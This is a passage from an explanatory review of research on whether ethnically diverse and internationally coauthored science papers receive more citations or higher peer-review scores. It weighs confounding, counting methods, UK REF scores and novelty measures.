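For each scientist with at least ten collaborators, AlShebli and colleagues calculated the ethnic diversity of everyone the scientist had published with and compared it with the average citations of the scientist's papers. The tenth with the most diverse collaborators had 47.67% more citations per paper than the tenth with the least diverse, more than four times the difference found when comparing papers.

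These figures are more exposed to confounding, because the study matched scientists on academic age, number of collaborators, discipline and university ranking, but not on earlier success. It could therefore match a chemist who had several famous papers with one who had none. The famous chemist will attract students and invitations from all over the world, so success may have produced the diversity.

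Cause and effect are hard to separate for individual scientists because both the diversity score and the citation average cover a scientist's whole publication record. If a researcher writes a highly cited paper with colleagues of her own origin and then spends twenty years working with people from ten countries, the early paper raises the citation average of someone the study counts as having diverse collaborators. In the analysis of papers, the authors' earlier citations at least come before the outcome.

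Only 16,512 of the 113,883 most diverse scientists remained after matching, so the 47.67% figure applies to about one in seven of them.

### The causal claim and the hiring advice

AlShebli and colleagues acknowledge that the correlation across subfields does not imply causation, and that diversity is not the only cause of the differences they found. They also note that highly ranked universities attract students from around the world, and they confirmed that papers from those universities have more diverse teams. But they argue that matching lets them establish causality despite such effects. Matching controls only for the factors they matched on, and only to the extent that the bins are narrow enough.

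Their other argument is that ethnicity has little to do with technical competence, so differences in authors' skill are unlikely to explain its link with citations. This may be right about ancestry, but in these four countries a non-British name often indicates immigration. Someone who moved from Shanghai to California for a doctorate had to compete with applicants from many countries. If immigrants are on average more strongly selected than researchers who stayed in their home countries, mixed teams will include more exceptional people, and their papers could receive more citations even if diversity itself has no benefit.

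Based on these results, AlShebli and colleagues advise recruiters to hire people whose ethnic origins complement those of existing staff, or people who have a record of collaborating across ethnic groups. Their data give less support to the second suggestion, because the ethnic mix among a paper's coauthors seemed to matter more than the diversity of those coauthors' other collaborators.

The study also compared teams that had formed by themselves, often because the members already knew and valued each other's work, and did not follow any laboratory that changed its hiring. A colleague chosen to complete an ethnic mix might not fit a project equally well. Even if diversity caused the whole 10.63% gain, one appointment would rarely produce a gain that large. Adding one person of a different origin to a team of three who share the same origin gives a diversity score of 0.375, which is probably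 still below the median in these data.

They also advise against treating multidisciplinarity as an end in itself, since mixing disciplines showed a weaker link with citations across subfields. Their regressions are less clear on this, because discipline diversity had a significant link in five of the eight broad fields, and in each of those the estimate was at least three times the one for ethnicity. The study therefore offers little guidance to a laboratory choosing between a chemist from another country and a statistician from its own.

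## International coauthorship and author origin measured separately

Bibliometricians measured the citation premium for international papers about two decades before Freeman and Huang studied ethnic origin, using only authors' addresses. *The Impact of International Collaborations with Highly Publishing Countries in Computer Science* (2025) traces the finding to a 1991 article by Narin, Stevens and Whitlow. They examined 28 fields for the European Commission and found that papers with authors in more than one European Community country received about twice as many citations as papers from a single institution. Since a paper from two countries also comes from two institutions, this comparison can't separate the effect of international collaboration from the effect of collaboration between institutions.

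Another article from the same year, *Bibliometric studies for the evaluation of trans-national research* (1991), covered two European Community programmes in biotechnology and environmental chemicals. Papers from the programmes had more multinational authorship than other papers in the same journals and were cited more over the next five years. The article attributes the extra citations to the multinational authorship, but the programmes may also have chosen strong teams and given them more money.

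The pattern still held for papers published in 2019. According to *A discussion of measuring the top-1 percent most-highly cited publications* (2022), the share of these papers that ranked in the most cited 1% almost doubled when the authors came from two of the United States, China and the European Union, and doubled again when all three took part.

### One paper counted for several countries

National rankings make the premium look like an achievement of each country involved. They often use whole counting, which credits a paper with authors in four countries as one full paper to each of the four. Waltman and van Eck (2015), in *Field-normalized citation impact indicators and the choice of an appropriate counting method*, show the problem with a world of two countries and four papers:

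| Paper | Countries | Citations divided by the world average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 0.6 |
| 2 | A | 1.2 |
| 3 | B | 0.2 |
| 4 | A and B | 2.0 |

Whole counting gives country A an average of (0.6 + 1.2 + 2.0) / 3 = 1.27 and country B an average of (0.2 + 2.0) / 2 = 1.10. Both countries score above the world average, which should be impossible, because paper 4, the most cited of the four, counts twice. Fractional counting gives each country half of that paper, and the scores fall to 1.12 for A and 0.80 for B.

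In papers from 2009 and 2010, whole counting raised the average country's score to about 1.13, so a country that scored 1.10 was slightly below average. The distortion also differs between countries. Fractional counting lowered Italy's score from 1.18 to 1.00 but the United States' only from 1.34 to 1.30, which moved the United States from eighth to fourth among 25 countries. The distortion has also grown over time, because internationally coauthored papers rose from 4.6% of the total in 1981 to 21.5% in 2010. A country's score can therefore rise for decades without the country improving relative to others.

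The same caution applies to figures for a single country. In *International research and national excellence*, Hill estimated that papers with only UK authors received 1.18 times the world average in citations, and papers with foreign coauthors 1.97 times. He concluded that the UK owes its excellent research performance to collaboration. But the world average includes international papers, so the average domestic paper worldwide must score below 1. Comparing the UK's domestic papers with the world average therefore understates their lead over other countries' domestic papers.

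Whole counting exaggerates national scores, but international papers still receive more citations when each paper counts once, as in most of the comparisons below.

### Six types of team

Mejia and colleagues recorded the countries where authors worked and inferred their origins from their names, so they could compare how each is linked to citations. They collected 139,560 papers on space, artificial intelligence, quantum research, management, sustainability and wellbeing. They sorted the papers by whether the authors worked at one institution, at several institutions in one country, or in several countries. They then split each group into teams with one inferred origin and teams with several, which gave six types of team.

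GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, assigned each author's name to one of 11 world regions. It agreed with a human coder on 76.7% of a sample of 300 names. The coder worked from the names alone, so this figure does not measure how often the model identified someone's real origin. Agreement was 100% for names that the coder placed in East and Central Asia and 94% for Western Europe, but only 31% for South America and 16% for North America.

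The low North American figure could make some teams look more diverse than they are. If the model puts one American called Smith in "North America" and another in "Western Europe", their joint paper looks mixed. Mejia and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis after merging the American and European categories in several ways. The share of teams with several origins fell by 4 to 8 percentage points, but the main results hardly changed.

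The AI papers are those with "AI" or "artificial intelligence" in the title. The largest topic among them is language models in healthcare, with 4,199 papers. Other large topics include generative AI in education and the effects of AI on organizations. A technical paper about a new way to train neural networks is excluded unless its title contains one of the two terms. The AI results therefore describe research on the uses of AI at least as much as research that develops it.

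Mejia and colleagues compared how often each type of team produced a top 10% paper with the figure for teams from one institution and one origin:

| Type of team | Top 10% ratio across the six domains | Statistically significant in |
|---|---|---|
| International, several origins | 1.65–2.77 | All six |
| International, one origin | 1.43–2.01 | All six |
| One institution, several origins | 0.90–1.39 | AI (1.24) and quantum (1.13) |

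International coauthorship was more strongly linked with citations than mixed author origins were. AlShebli and colleagues advise hiring people of different ethnic origins. Teams with several origins at one institution match that advice most closely, and in four of the six domains they did not clearly outperform teams with one origin. Even the ratio of 1.24 in AI may partly reflect team size.

Mixed author origins made more of a difference among international teams. In wellbeing, the ratio was 1.43 for international teams with authors of one origin and 1.69 for those with authors of several origins. In sustainability, the ratios were 2.01 and 2.77.

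The two kinds of diversity also overlap. Between 70% and 84% of international papers had authors of several origins, compared with 29–40% of papers from one institution. This overlap probably affected the 10.63% that AlShebli and colleagues reported, because they did not match papers on international coauthorship.

All of these ratios use papers from a single institution as the baseline, as Narin, Stevens and Whitlow did in 1991. They therefore combine any benefit of a foreign partner with any benefit of a second institution. Freeman and Huang found that papers with more addresses received more citations even when every address was in the United States, so the citation advantage of international papers is probably smaller when the comparison is with domestic papers from several universities.

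### Comparing teams of the same size

Papers from one institution and one origin typically had two or three authors, while papers by international teams of several origins typically had four in management and sustainability and eight in space research. To control for team size, Mejia and colleagues compared teams within five size bands and gave each band the same weight for every type of team, much as AlShebli and colleagues weighted the cells in their matching.

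These are the results for international teams of several origins:

| Domain | Raw ratio | Ratio at equal team size | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sustainability | 2.77 | 2.67 | 2.06–3.46 |
| Space | 2.59 | No stable estimate | – |
| AI | 1.96 | 2.04 | 1.77–2.34 |
| Quantum | 1.92 | 1.38 | 1.28–1.49 |
| Wellbeing | 1.69 | 1.87 | 1.49–2.35 |
| Management | 1.65 | 1.50 | 1.28–1.75 |

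Team size explains more than half of the premium in quantum research and about a quarter in management, but none of it in AI or wellbeing. The AI premium rises slightly when adjusted for team size, but the change is well within the margin of error. The choice of years matters more in AI, because leaving out papers from 2025 raises the raw ratio from 1.96 to 2.37. Those papers were so new when Mejia and colleagues counted citations that a single citation could put one in the top 10%.

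In space research, large teams from one institution and one origin were too rare for a reliable comparison, but Mejia and colleagues could still compare international teams with one another. Among international teams of up to six authors, those with several origins were about as likely to produce a top 10% paper as those with one. Among international teams of seven or more, 19% of papers by teams of several origins reached the top 10%, compared with 10% of papers by teams of one origin. Team size may still explain part of this gap, because the larger group has no upper limit and can include consortia of several hundred authors.

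At equal team size, the data in five of the six domains were compatible with adding the two premiums together. For example, if international teams of one origin had a ratio of 1.6 and mixed teams at one institution had 1.2, an international mixed team would have 1.6 + 1.2 − 1 = 1.8. The combined premium clearly exceeded the sum only in sustainability. Mejia and colleagues suggest that papers by international mixed teams reach two separate audiences, but two confounders could add up in the same way. A travel budget might bring foreign partners while a university's reputation brings staff from abroad, and both the budget and the reputation might raise citations.

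### Comparing topics and countries

Mejia and colleagues also used citation links to divide each domain into 12 to 26 topics. In 113 of the 124 topics, papers by teams with more diverse origins tended to receive more citations, but the correlations were weak, with domain averages of 0.06 to 0.17. This is evidence against the explanation that diverse teams are cited more only because they work on popular topics. Team size could still explain the result, because Mejia and colleagues did not control for the number of authors in these correlations.

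The comparison between topics looked different. In AI, topics with more diverse teams tended to have fewer citations per paper, with a correlation of −0.46. The correlation was also negative in management, wellbeing and sustainability, but positive in space and quantum research. Mejia and colleagues suggest that this could be a case of Simpson's paradox, in which a relationship holds within every group but reverses when the groups are combined. An invented example with 200 papers shows how it works:

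| | Teams of several origins | Teams of one origin |
|---|---|---|
| Popular topic | 20 papers, averaging 30 citations | 80 papers, averaging 25 citations |
| Less popular topic | 80 papers, averaging 12 citations | 20 papers, averaging 10 citations |
| Both topics | 100 papers, averaging 15.6 citations | 100 papers, averaging 22 citations |

Mixed teams have 20% more citations within each topic, but 29% fewer overall, because most of them work on the less popular topic.

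The real data do not establish such a reversal. None of the correlations between topics was statistically distinguishable from zero. The AI figure comes from only 12 topics, and its confidence interval runs from −0.82 to 0.16. In sustainability and wellbeing, leaving out a single topic could change the correlation's sign. When Mejia and colleagues merged all the American and European origins, the AI correlation weakened to −0.27 and the other three negative correlations became zero or positive. They did not test whether dividing the papers into more or fewer topics would change the result.

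Mejia and colleagues also depart from the usual definition of Simpson's paradox, which requires the relationship to reverse when all the papers are put together. They look instead for a positive relationship within topics and a negative one between them. The relationship did not reverse in their data, since papers with more diverse teams had more citations in all six domains even without separating the papers by topic.

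Topics may matter more for the international premium. In space, sustainability and wellbeing, topics with more international teams had significantly more citations per paper, with correlations of 0.43 to 0.52. Some of the premium in those domains could therefore come from what international teams study.

Countries with more international papers also had higher average citations in every domain except wellbeing, where the relationship was too weak to detect. But Mejia and colleagues used whole counting here, so one highly cited paper raises both the diversity and the citations of every country on it. The country results therefore partly repeat the results for papers. There are also clear exceptions, such as China, which was among the least diverse countries on both measures in nearly every domain but had a higher citation average than the median country in four of the six.

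### What happens when other factors enter

Mejia and colleagues did not adjust for authors' seniority, funding or institutional prestige, and describe their results as associations. These omissions matter because established scientists collaborate abroad more. *International Research Collaboration Among Top Performers* (2025) found that scientists write a larger share of their papers with international coauthors as they publish more and appear more often in internationally visible journals. It attributes high levels of international collaboration mainly to the experience and contacts scientists accumulate over a career.

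Two recent studies led by Yi Zhao of Anhui University included international coauthorship as a control in their regressions, though it was not their main subject. With some other factors held constant, its estimated link with citations was small in one study and negative in the other.

In *The Effect of Gender Diversity on Scientific Team Impact*, Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) analysed 133,858 papers, mostly in biomedicine, that the open-access publisher PLOS published from 2007 to 2015. They controlled for discipline, year, and the numbers of authors, institutions and countries. The coefficient for international papers was 0.037 on a logarithmic scale, and each additional country added 0.013. Together, these amount to about 5% more citations for a paper from two countries than for a paper from one. One additional author corresponded to almost 4% more citations. In teams of six or fewer,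 they found no statistically significant difference between international and domestic papers.

By comparison, Mejia and colleagues found that international teams of several origins averaged 44–96% more citations than teams from one institution and one origin. The added controls may not explain the whole difference between the two results, because the PLOS study compared international teams with all domestic ones, including those from several universities, and covered other fields and earlier years. It also had no data on the authors' earlier success or funding, so even the 5% estimate could be too high. Its results may not hold for East Asian teams, because the researchers excluded authors with common Chinese and Korean surnames, whose gender they could not infer reliably.

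Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Single-Dimension Novelty*, did control for earlier success, using the coauthors' average h-index. A scientist has an h-index of 20 if 20 of their papers have at least 20 citations each. They studied 15,078 papers published in *Nature Communications* between 2016 and 2021, and also controlled for team size, number of references, year, research area, and the type of novelty the authors claimed. With these controls, international papers had about 16% fewer citations over five years than domestic ones, and their odds of being a top 10% paper were about 14% lower.

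This result does not mean that foreign partners reduce citations, because the same selective journal had accepted all of the papers, and that selection can distort the comparison.

### How controlling for the journal can hide an effect

*Utilising structural causal models to improve the study of science* (2024) explains that researchers should usually control for a confounder but not for a mediator, a step through which collaboration produces its effect. Funding that a team had before it found a foreign partner is a confounder, while the journal that later accepts the paper may be a mediator.

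Suppose foreign partners improve papers, so that 40% of international papers reach a leading journal, compared with 20% of otherwise similar domestic papers. Suppose also that papers in leading journals get 30 citations each and the rest get 10. International papers then average 18 citations and domestic papers 14, so collaboration raises citations by 29%. But a researcher who compares papers within the same kind of journal will find no difference between international and domestic papers, and may conclude that collaboration has no effect.

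Controlling for the journal can remove much of a real effect, because a paper's journal predicts its citations so well. *A two-stage model for factors influencing citation counts* (2025) reports that researchers often find the journal's impact factor to be the most reliable bibliometric predictor. Leading journals may choose papers that would attract citations anywhere, or they may bring papers extra readers. *Inferring the causal effect of journals on citations* (2019) tries to separate these explanations by comparing citations to preprints with citations to their published versions. Under either explanation, a funder interested in the total effect of collaboration could underestimate it by controlling for the journal.

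Studying a single journal can even make a zero effect look negative, because acceptance is a collider, a variable that two others both influence. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) gives the example of two diseases that are unrelated in the population but can each put someone in hospital. Among hospital patients, those with one disease are less likely to have the other.

In a journal, the two influences could be a paper's appeal to readers and its authors' connections. Suppose international and domestic teams each write the same number of papers that will get 10, 20, 30 and 40 citations. Editors accept only the domestic papers that will get 40, but they know the international teams better and accept their papers that will get 30 or 40. The accepted international papers then average 35 citations, 12.5% fewer than the domestic papers' 40, although the two groups do equally good work.

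Nobody knows whether editors at *Nature Communications* behave like this. The negative result could also be real, since working across languages and time zones is difficult. But the study included no rejected papers, so it can't distinguish these explanations. The PLOS study has a milder version of the same problem, with 87% of its papers in one journal, *PLOS One*.

Because these regressions hold team size constant, they in effect compare a foreign coauthor with a domestic one in the same place on the team. That comparison suits a funder choosing between a foreign and a domestic partner. But a foreign partner usually makes a team larger, so a funder deciding whether to pay for an additional one also needs to count whatever the extra person contributes.

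Mejia and colleagues recommend that future studies adjust for the year, the field and the journal. It would be more useful to report results both with and without the journal adjustment. If the premium disappeared only after adjusting for the journal, international teams' advantage would come from getting into better journals, and the next question would be whether their papers deserved to be published there.

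## Whether expert reviewers also rate international papers higher

Because of the audience effect, citation counts cannot show whether international papers are better or only better known. Reviewers' scores are less affected. In a formal assessment, two or three experts read each paper however well known it is, so a coauthor's seminars and contacts abroad do not add to the score. A famous name may still impress a reviewer, which is a separate bias.

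Thelwall, Kousha and colleagues (2024), in *Which international co-authorships produce higher quality journal articles?*, used 2021 REF scores for 148,977 articles by UK researchers. In most subjects, articles with foreign coauthors scored higher than domestic articles with the same number of authors. The advantage depended heavily on where the foreign coauthors worked.

### How the 2021 REF scored papers

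UK universities submitted an average of 2.5 outputs per researcher, and at most five, published between 2014 and 2020. More than 1,000 assessors, mostly senior UK academics, worked in panels for 34 subject units, such as physics or law. Usually, two assessors scored an article separately and then agreed on a joint score. The whole panel discussed the scores to check that no assessor was too lenient or too strict.

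The assessors judged articles on originality, significance and rigour. According to the University of Oxford's *REF 2021 Guidance and Framework*, four stars meant world-leading quality, three stars internationally excellent, two stars recognised internationally, and one star recognised nationally. Assessors had reason to be careful, because the REF determines how funders divide about £14 billion among universities over seven years. A four-star article earns four times as much as a three-star article, and articles with one or two stars earn nothing.

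The criteria did not reward international teams as such. By contrast, an earlier study of coauthorship used scores from an Italian assessment in which reviewers had to rate "internationalization". Thelwall, Kousha and colleagues (2023) point out in *Why are coauthored academic articles more cited* that those reviewers may have given higher scores simply because a paper had foreign coauthors.

Some of the REF's rules could still have favoured international papers indirectly. Edinburgh Napier University's *Main Panel A supplementary criteria* lists "the scale, challenge and logistical difficulty posed by the research" among the signs of quality in health and the life sciences. A clinical trial in six countries would do well on this criterion. In 11 units, assessors who could not agree on a score could look up how an article's citations compared with those of other articles, which may have reintroduced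 a little of the audience effect.

### Higher scores in most subjects

Thelwall and colleagues ran a separate ordinal regression for each unit. This method uses the order of the star ratings without assuming they are equally far apart. It estimates an odds ratio, the factor by which the odds of a higher score differ between international and domestic articles.

For example, if 40% of domestic articles get four stars, their odds are 40/60, or 0.67. An odds ratio of 1.5 would raise the odds for international articles to 1.0, so 50% of them would get four stars. The method assumes that the same ratio applies at every level, so if 80% of domestic articles get at least three stars, about 86% of international ones would.

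The model also included the logarithm of the number of authors, so it compared international teams with domestic teams of the same size. It treated going from two to four authors as equivalent to going from ten to twenty.

International articles had higher odds of a better score in 27 of the 34 units. The difference was statistically significant in 15 units and in all four broad panels that combine the units. If the direction in each unit were decided by a coin toss, the chance of 27 or more favouring international articles would be about 1 in 2,400. The preprint's first version, *Are internationally co-authored journal articles better quality?* (2022), also found the advantage in 27 units.

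The analysis used fewer than 148,977 articles, because that total includes duplicates of articles submitted by several coauthors. The companion study of author numbers started with the same data and had 122,331 articles left after the removal of duplicates within units and articles not found in Scopus, a citation database.

The advantage was largest in business and economics. Unusually, articles with more authors did not score higher in these subjects, but articles with foreign authors did. In public health, the allied health professions and agriculture, larger teams scored much higher, but foreign partners made hardly any difference. In engineering, the estimate for international articles was negative.

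The published article gives conflicting results for the unit that combines media studies with library and information management. One passage reports a statistically significant disadvantage for international articles there, and another reports none in any unit. REF's *Panel criteria and working methods* (2019) describes the unit as covering two broad fields that are often academically distinct. A disadvantage could therefore appear if the field with more foreign coauthors also tended to get lower scores.

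A 2015 analysis of the previous REF by the Higher Education Funding Council for England found that international coauthorship significantly predicted top scores in only three of 36 fields: clinical medicine, earth and environmental sciences, and computer science. But the model had 32 explanatory variables, including a paper's citations and the number of countries on it. Holding the number of countries constant leaves almost nothing for international coauthorship to explain. Controlling for citations could also hide a real benefit, as controlling for the journal can. Thelwall and colleagues therefore consider the results uninformative about international collaboration.

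### Scores by partner country

In a second set of regressions, Thelwall and colleagues replaced the yes-or-no variable with each country's share of the authors. An article with seven authors in the UK and three in Kenya counted as 70% British and 30% Kenyan. They ran these regressions on the four broad panels rather than individual units, because most units had too few articles from many of the countries.

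In health and the life sciences, Israel had an odds ratio of 3.9. This compares an article written entirely in Israel with one written entirely in the UK, although every article in the data has at least one UK author. For a team split evenly between the two countries, the model implies an odds ratio of the square root of 3.9, or about 2.0. For a team with one Israeli author among ten, it implies 3.9 to the power of 0.1, or about 1.15. Thelwall and colleagues instead multiply the ratio by the country's share of authors. This gives 1.95 for the evenly split team, which is close to the model's value, but 0.39 for the team of ten, which wrongly indicates a disadvantage.

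Papers with coauthors in countries that spend a large share of GDP on research generally scored higher. In health and the life sciences, the odds of a higher score mostly rose with coauthors from countries that spent more than the UK's 1.67% of GDP and fell with coauthors from countries that spent less. The pattern was similar, though less consistent, in the physical and social sciences.

A partner country's own citation record mattered less. In the three science panels, almost every country whose papers had more citations than the UK's went with higher scores, but so did many countries whose papers had fewer. Thelwall and colleagues correlated the countries' regression coefficients with their citation averages and their research spending:

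| Broad panel | Correlation with citation average | Correlation with research spending |
|---|---|---|
| Health and life sciences | 0.33 | 0.63 |
| Physical sciences and engineering | 0.46 | 0.58 |
| Social sciences | 0.34 | 0.43 |
| Arts and humanities | 0.00 | 0.35 |

Including only countries with statistically significant coefficients raised the correlation with research spending in health and the life sciences to 0.89. This removes unreliable estimates, but also countries whose partners made little difference, and removing those countries raises a correlation by itself.

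Research spending may also be a proxy for another factor. The preprint's first version compared the country results with national income and human development instead. Rich countries tend to rank high on all of these measures, so the correlations cannot show that research spending itself improves the papers.

Some countries do not fit the general pattern. Articles with Spanish coauthors scored higher in the social sciences but lower in the physical sciences and the humanities. Qatar's papers were cited about as often as the UK's, but articles with coauthors there scored lower in the physical sciences. In health and the life sciences, articles with Chinese authors scored above UK-only articles on average, but the regression showed little or no difference. Thelwall and colleagues suggest that many of those articles may also have had American authors.

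Adding a partner from a country associated with lower scores does not necessarily lower an article's score. Like the regressions by Zhao and colleagues, the model compares a foreign author with a domestic one in the same place on the team. In health and the life sciences, doubling the number of authors corresponded to 68% higher odds of a better score. Suppose a team of four UK authors adds a fifth from a country with an odds ratio of 0.5. The foreign author's 20% share multiplies the odds by 0.87, but the larger team multiplies them by 1.18, so the model predicts odds of a better score about 3% higher than before.

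The association was weaker in other fields. Doubling the number of authors corresponded to 21% higher odds in the physical sciences and engineering, 16% in the social sciences and 10% in the arts and humanities.

### Why partners in poorer countries went with lower scores

One possible reason is that researchers in countries that spend less on research often have less equipment, weaker training and less help with writing in English, so they may be able to contribute less to a joint project. This fits the correlation with research spending, but so do explanations unrelated to the quality of the research.

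The topics may interest UK assessors less. Thelwall and colleagues give the example of dengue, a mosquito-borne disease that is a growing threat in tropical countries but in the UK may seem much less important than cancer. They suggest a similar explanation for the negative result in engineering. UK engineers often work abroad on development projects, such as creating new building materials for places with few resources, and assessors may not have valued this work.

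Assessors may also be biased against the research itself, for example when it criticises colonial history or puts more weight on local benefits than on theory. Unlike the Italian assessment, the REF did not consult outside experts, so its mostly British panels made the final decisions. Thelwall and colleagues call such bias the most worrying possibility and ask for urgent research into it.

Some projects have goals other than a four-star article. A UK researcher may work with a colleague abroad partly to help the colleague build a laboratory or publish in international journals, and development agencies often fund projects for their practical benefits. A low score for the resulting article would not mean the project had failed. Universities could also report such benefits in the parts of the REF that assess impact and research environment.

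Assessors may instead have penalised "helicopter research", in which scientists from a rich country collect data in a poor one with little local involvement. In that case, a low score would reflect how the team treated its partners.

Thelwall and colleagues could not tell these explanations apart. Comparing articles on the same topic would help. If UK-only articles on dengue scored as low as those by British and Brazilian teams, the topic would explain the low scores better than the partners would. To test for bias, assessors from the partner countries could rescore the same articles.

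### More authors, higher quality and more citations

In the companion study, Thelwall and colleagues tested whether articles with more authors are better, whatever country the authors work in. They calculated the rank correlation between the number of authors and the score for the study's 122,331 articles.

In health, the life sciences and the physical sciences, the correlations were between 0.2 and 0.4. They were weaker in engineering and most social sciences, and close to zero in most of the arts and humanities. With Scopus's subject categories instead of the REF's, the correlation was negative in decision sciences, which include statistics and management science.

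Articles with more authors tended to have more citations in all 34 units, including those where assessors scored them no higher. The clearest example is art and design, where articles with one author had the fewest citations but scored substantially higher than articles with two to six authors. Anyone judging by citations would conclude that art historians and designers should collaborate more, but the assessors' scores don't support that conclusion.

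In subjects like this, something other than quality must account for the extra citations. It could be the audience effect, self-citation or the choice of topic, but the study did not separate these. It also did not separate foreign coauthors from domestic ones, so it cannot show how much of international papers' citation advantage is unrelated to quality. But international teams are usually larger, so comparing citations without accounting for team size will exaggerate the benefit of foreign partners in these subjects too.

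In health and the sciences, both scores and citations rose with the number of authors, so citations are less misleading there. Thelwall and colleagues still see signs of an audience effect, because average scores rose quickly as small teams grew and then levelled off, while citations kept rising more steadily. They argue that a fiftieth author adds little to an article's quality but may still bring new readers. However, the scale could produce some of this difference between scores and citations, because scores are capped at four stars and citations have no upper limit.

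### Other reasons for the higher scores

The main REF result is good evidence that the advantage of international papers is not only an audience effect. It is much weaker evidence that foreign partners cause the higher scores, because the model controlled only for the number of authors. AlShebli and colleagues at least matched papers on the authors' earlier citations and their universities' rankings, but Thelwall and colleagues had no measure of either, or of funding.

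Funding is a likely confounder. Most EU research programmes require partners in several countries and award the money competitively, so the winning teams may be stronger than others even without their foreign partners. Thelwall and colleagues also suggest that researchers may save their best ideas for large international grants.

Reputation may explain some of the large advantage in economics and business, if leading American departments mostly invite the strongest UK economists to collaborate.

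The assessors could also see authors' names and institutions. Assessors with a conflict of interest could not score an article, but the others could still favour people they admired. It is hard to say whether this helped international papers. British assessors probably know more researchers in the UK than abroad, and international teams have fewer UK authors than domestic teams of the same size. But a coauthor at a famous foreign university may impress them. Such universities are mostly in countries that spend a lot on research, so this could also produce some of the pattern by partner country.

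Journals could also influence assessors' scores, despite the instruction to ignore them. Times Higher Education's *High REF scores linked to strong journal impact factors* reported that articles in highly cited journals often got high scores, although the correlation was weak or moderate in many subjects. If foreign partners help a team get into a better-known journal, assessors might score the article higher because of the journal. The correlation could also arise because editors and assessors recognise the same good papers.

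Selection is harder to correct for, because universities submitted only what they considered their researchers' best work. Thelwall explains in *Is big team research fair in national research assessments?* that the REF gives a coauthored article full credit, however many authors it has. Researchers who join many international teams therefore have more full-credit articles to choose from.

In an invented example, every article has a 20% chance of deserving four stars, whoever wrote it. One researcher writes two domestic articles, another writes six international ones, and each submits their best article. The chance that the submitted article deserves four stars is 36% for the domestic researcher and 74% for the international one. The international articles submitted to the REF would score much higher, even though international articles were no better on average.

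Selection can also hide a real difference in quality between international and domestic articles. If domestic teams write more of the weak articles and universities leave those out, the gap will be smaller among submitted articles than among all articles. The REF data include only submitted articles, so nobody can tell from them which effect is larger.

Every article has a UK author, so the results may not hold for countries with much less research funding, or for partnerships that do not include the UK. The results also show only how joint articles compare with UK-only articles. In health and the life sciences, articles with Malaysian authors scored 0.42 stars below UK-only articles on average, before any adjustment for the number of authors. Those joint articles could still be better than what the Malaysian researchers would have written on their own, but the REF has no articles by Malaysian-only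 teams to compare them with.

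## Whether the extra citations come from newer ideas or a larger audience

REF reviewers gave international papers higher scores in most subjects, so these papers' extra citations are unlikely to come only from a larger audience. The scores do not show what share of the extra citations does come from a larger audience. Researchers have tried to find out by studying what papers cite and who cites them.

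If mixed teams are cited more because their members know different things and so have better ideas, their papers should combine earlier knowledge in more unusual ways. If they are cited more because they have wider networks, the extra citations should come mainly from the authors' own countries, communities and contacts. Those citations should also come sooner, because contacts hear about a paper soon after it appears, whereas readers can take years to recognise unusual work. Both explanations could be partly right, so the most important question is how much each contributes.

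Mejia and colleagues consider the audience explanation better supported, relying mainly on two studies whose results are weaker than they first appear. One found that international papers were no more novel than others, and the other traced the extra citations of ethnically diverse teams to a more diverse audience.

### Computing novelty from pairs of cited journals

Wagner, Whetsell and Mukherjee (2018), in *International Research Collaboration*, tested the prediction about novelty on roughly 840,000 papers from 2005. They used a measure that Brian Uzzi and colleagues had published in 2013, which works in five steps:

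1. List every pair of journals that appear together in a paper's references.
2. Count how often each pair appears together across the whole database.
3. Shuffle the citations at random several times and count how often the pair appears together by chance.
4. Subtract the average chance count from the real count and divide by the standard deviation of the chance counts. The result is the pair's z-score.
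5. Rank the paper's pairs by z-score, then record the median and the tenth percentile, which is the value that a tenth of the pairs fall below.

In an invented example, two chemistry journals appear together 500 times in real reference lists and an average of 300 times in the shuffled ones, with a standard deviation of 40. Their z-score is (500 − 300) / 40 = 5, so the pair is common. A chemistry journal and an archaeology journal appear together 20 times in the real lists and an average of 60 times in the shuffled ones, with a standard deviation of 8. Their z-score is −5, so the pair is unusual.

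Wagner and colleagues called a paper novel if its tenth percentile was below zero, which was true of 35% of papers. They called it conventional if its median was at least as high as the median for all papers. A paper can be both if most of its combinations of references are familiar and a few are unusual. Uzzi and colleagues had found that such papers were twice as likely as the average paper to become highly cited, so Wagner and colleagues expected international teams to write more of them. *The geography of novel and atypical research* (2025) uses the same idea to compare countries and examines the role of international collaboration in the differences between them.

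### Slightly more conventional papers

Wagner and colleagues found that international papers were slightly less novel and slightly more conventional. With the number of authors, number of references and field held constant, each additional country was associated with about 5% lower odds of a paper being novel and 6.5% higher odds of it being conventional. For an average paper, a second country would reduce the chance of being novel from 35% to 33.8% and raise the chance of being conventional from 50% to 51.6%.

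These differences are statistically significant because the sample is so large. The number of countries accounts for less than 0.1% of the variation in novelty, so it is safer to conclude that international papers were about as novel as domestic ones. This is still a problem for the better-ideas explanation, because each additional country in the same data was associated with about four more citations but no gain in novelty.

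Wagner and colleagues also sorted papers into four groups, according to whether they were novel, conventional, both or neither. They repeated this with data from Scopus and described the results as consistent. The two databases disagree about the most interesting group, the papers that are both:

| Type of paper | Change in odds per additional country, Web of Science | Change in odds per additional country, Scopus |
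|---|---|---|
| Novel and conventional | −1% (not significant) | +5% |
| Novel only | −5% | −4% |
| Conventional only | +3% | +9% |

The odds are relative to papers that are neither novel nor conventional. In Scopus, papers from more countries were more likely to belong to the group that Uzzi and colleagues linked to high citations. The effect is small. Adding a second country would raise that group's share of papers from about 8.6% to 8.8%. The Scopus model is the weaker of the two because it had no controls for field or number of authors. Still, its result doesn't support the claim that international teams write fewer papers of this kind.

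The comparison also depends on holding team size constant, because larger teams wrote more novel papers. In a logarithmic version of the model, doubling the number of authors raised the novelty score by 7.7 points, while doubling the number of countries lowered it by 4.4. If two researchers in one country join two in another, both numbers double, and this version predicts a slightly higher novelty score than for either original pair. The version without logarithms, which adds the same amount for every author, predicts a slightly lower one. Adding a single foreign author to a domestic team of four would lower the score in both versions.

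Other evidence on novelty is mixed. Mejia and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Shin, Kim and Kogler, which found that China's international papers were not significantly more novel than its domestic ones. Wagner and colleagues cite earlier work by Larivière and others, which found that papers from several countries combined references in more unusual ways than papers by one or two authors. Team size could explain that difference.

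### The costs of working at a distance

Wagner and colleagues suggest that distance offsets some of the benefit of a team's varied knowledge. Coauthors in different time zones have fewer hours to talk and have to travel to meet. They may also keep disagreements to themselves and leave decisions to the lead author. Those who are not fluent in English may misunderstand instructions or avoid the loose discussion in which new ideas come up.

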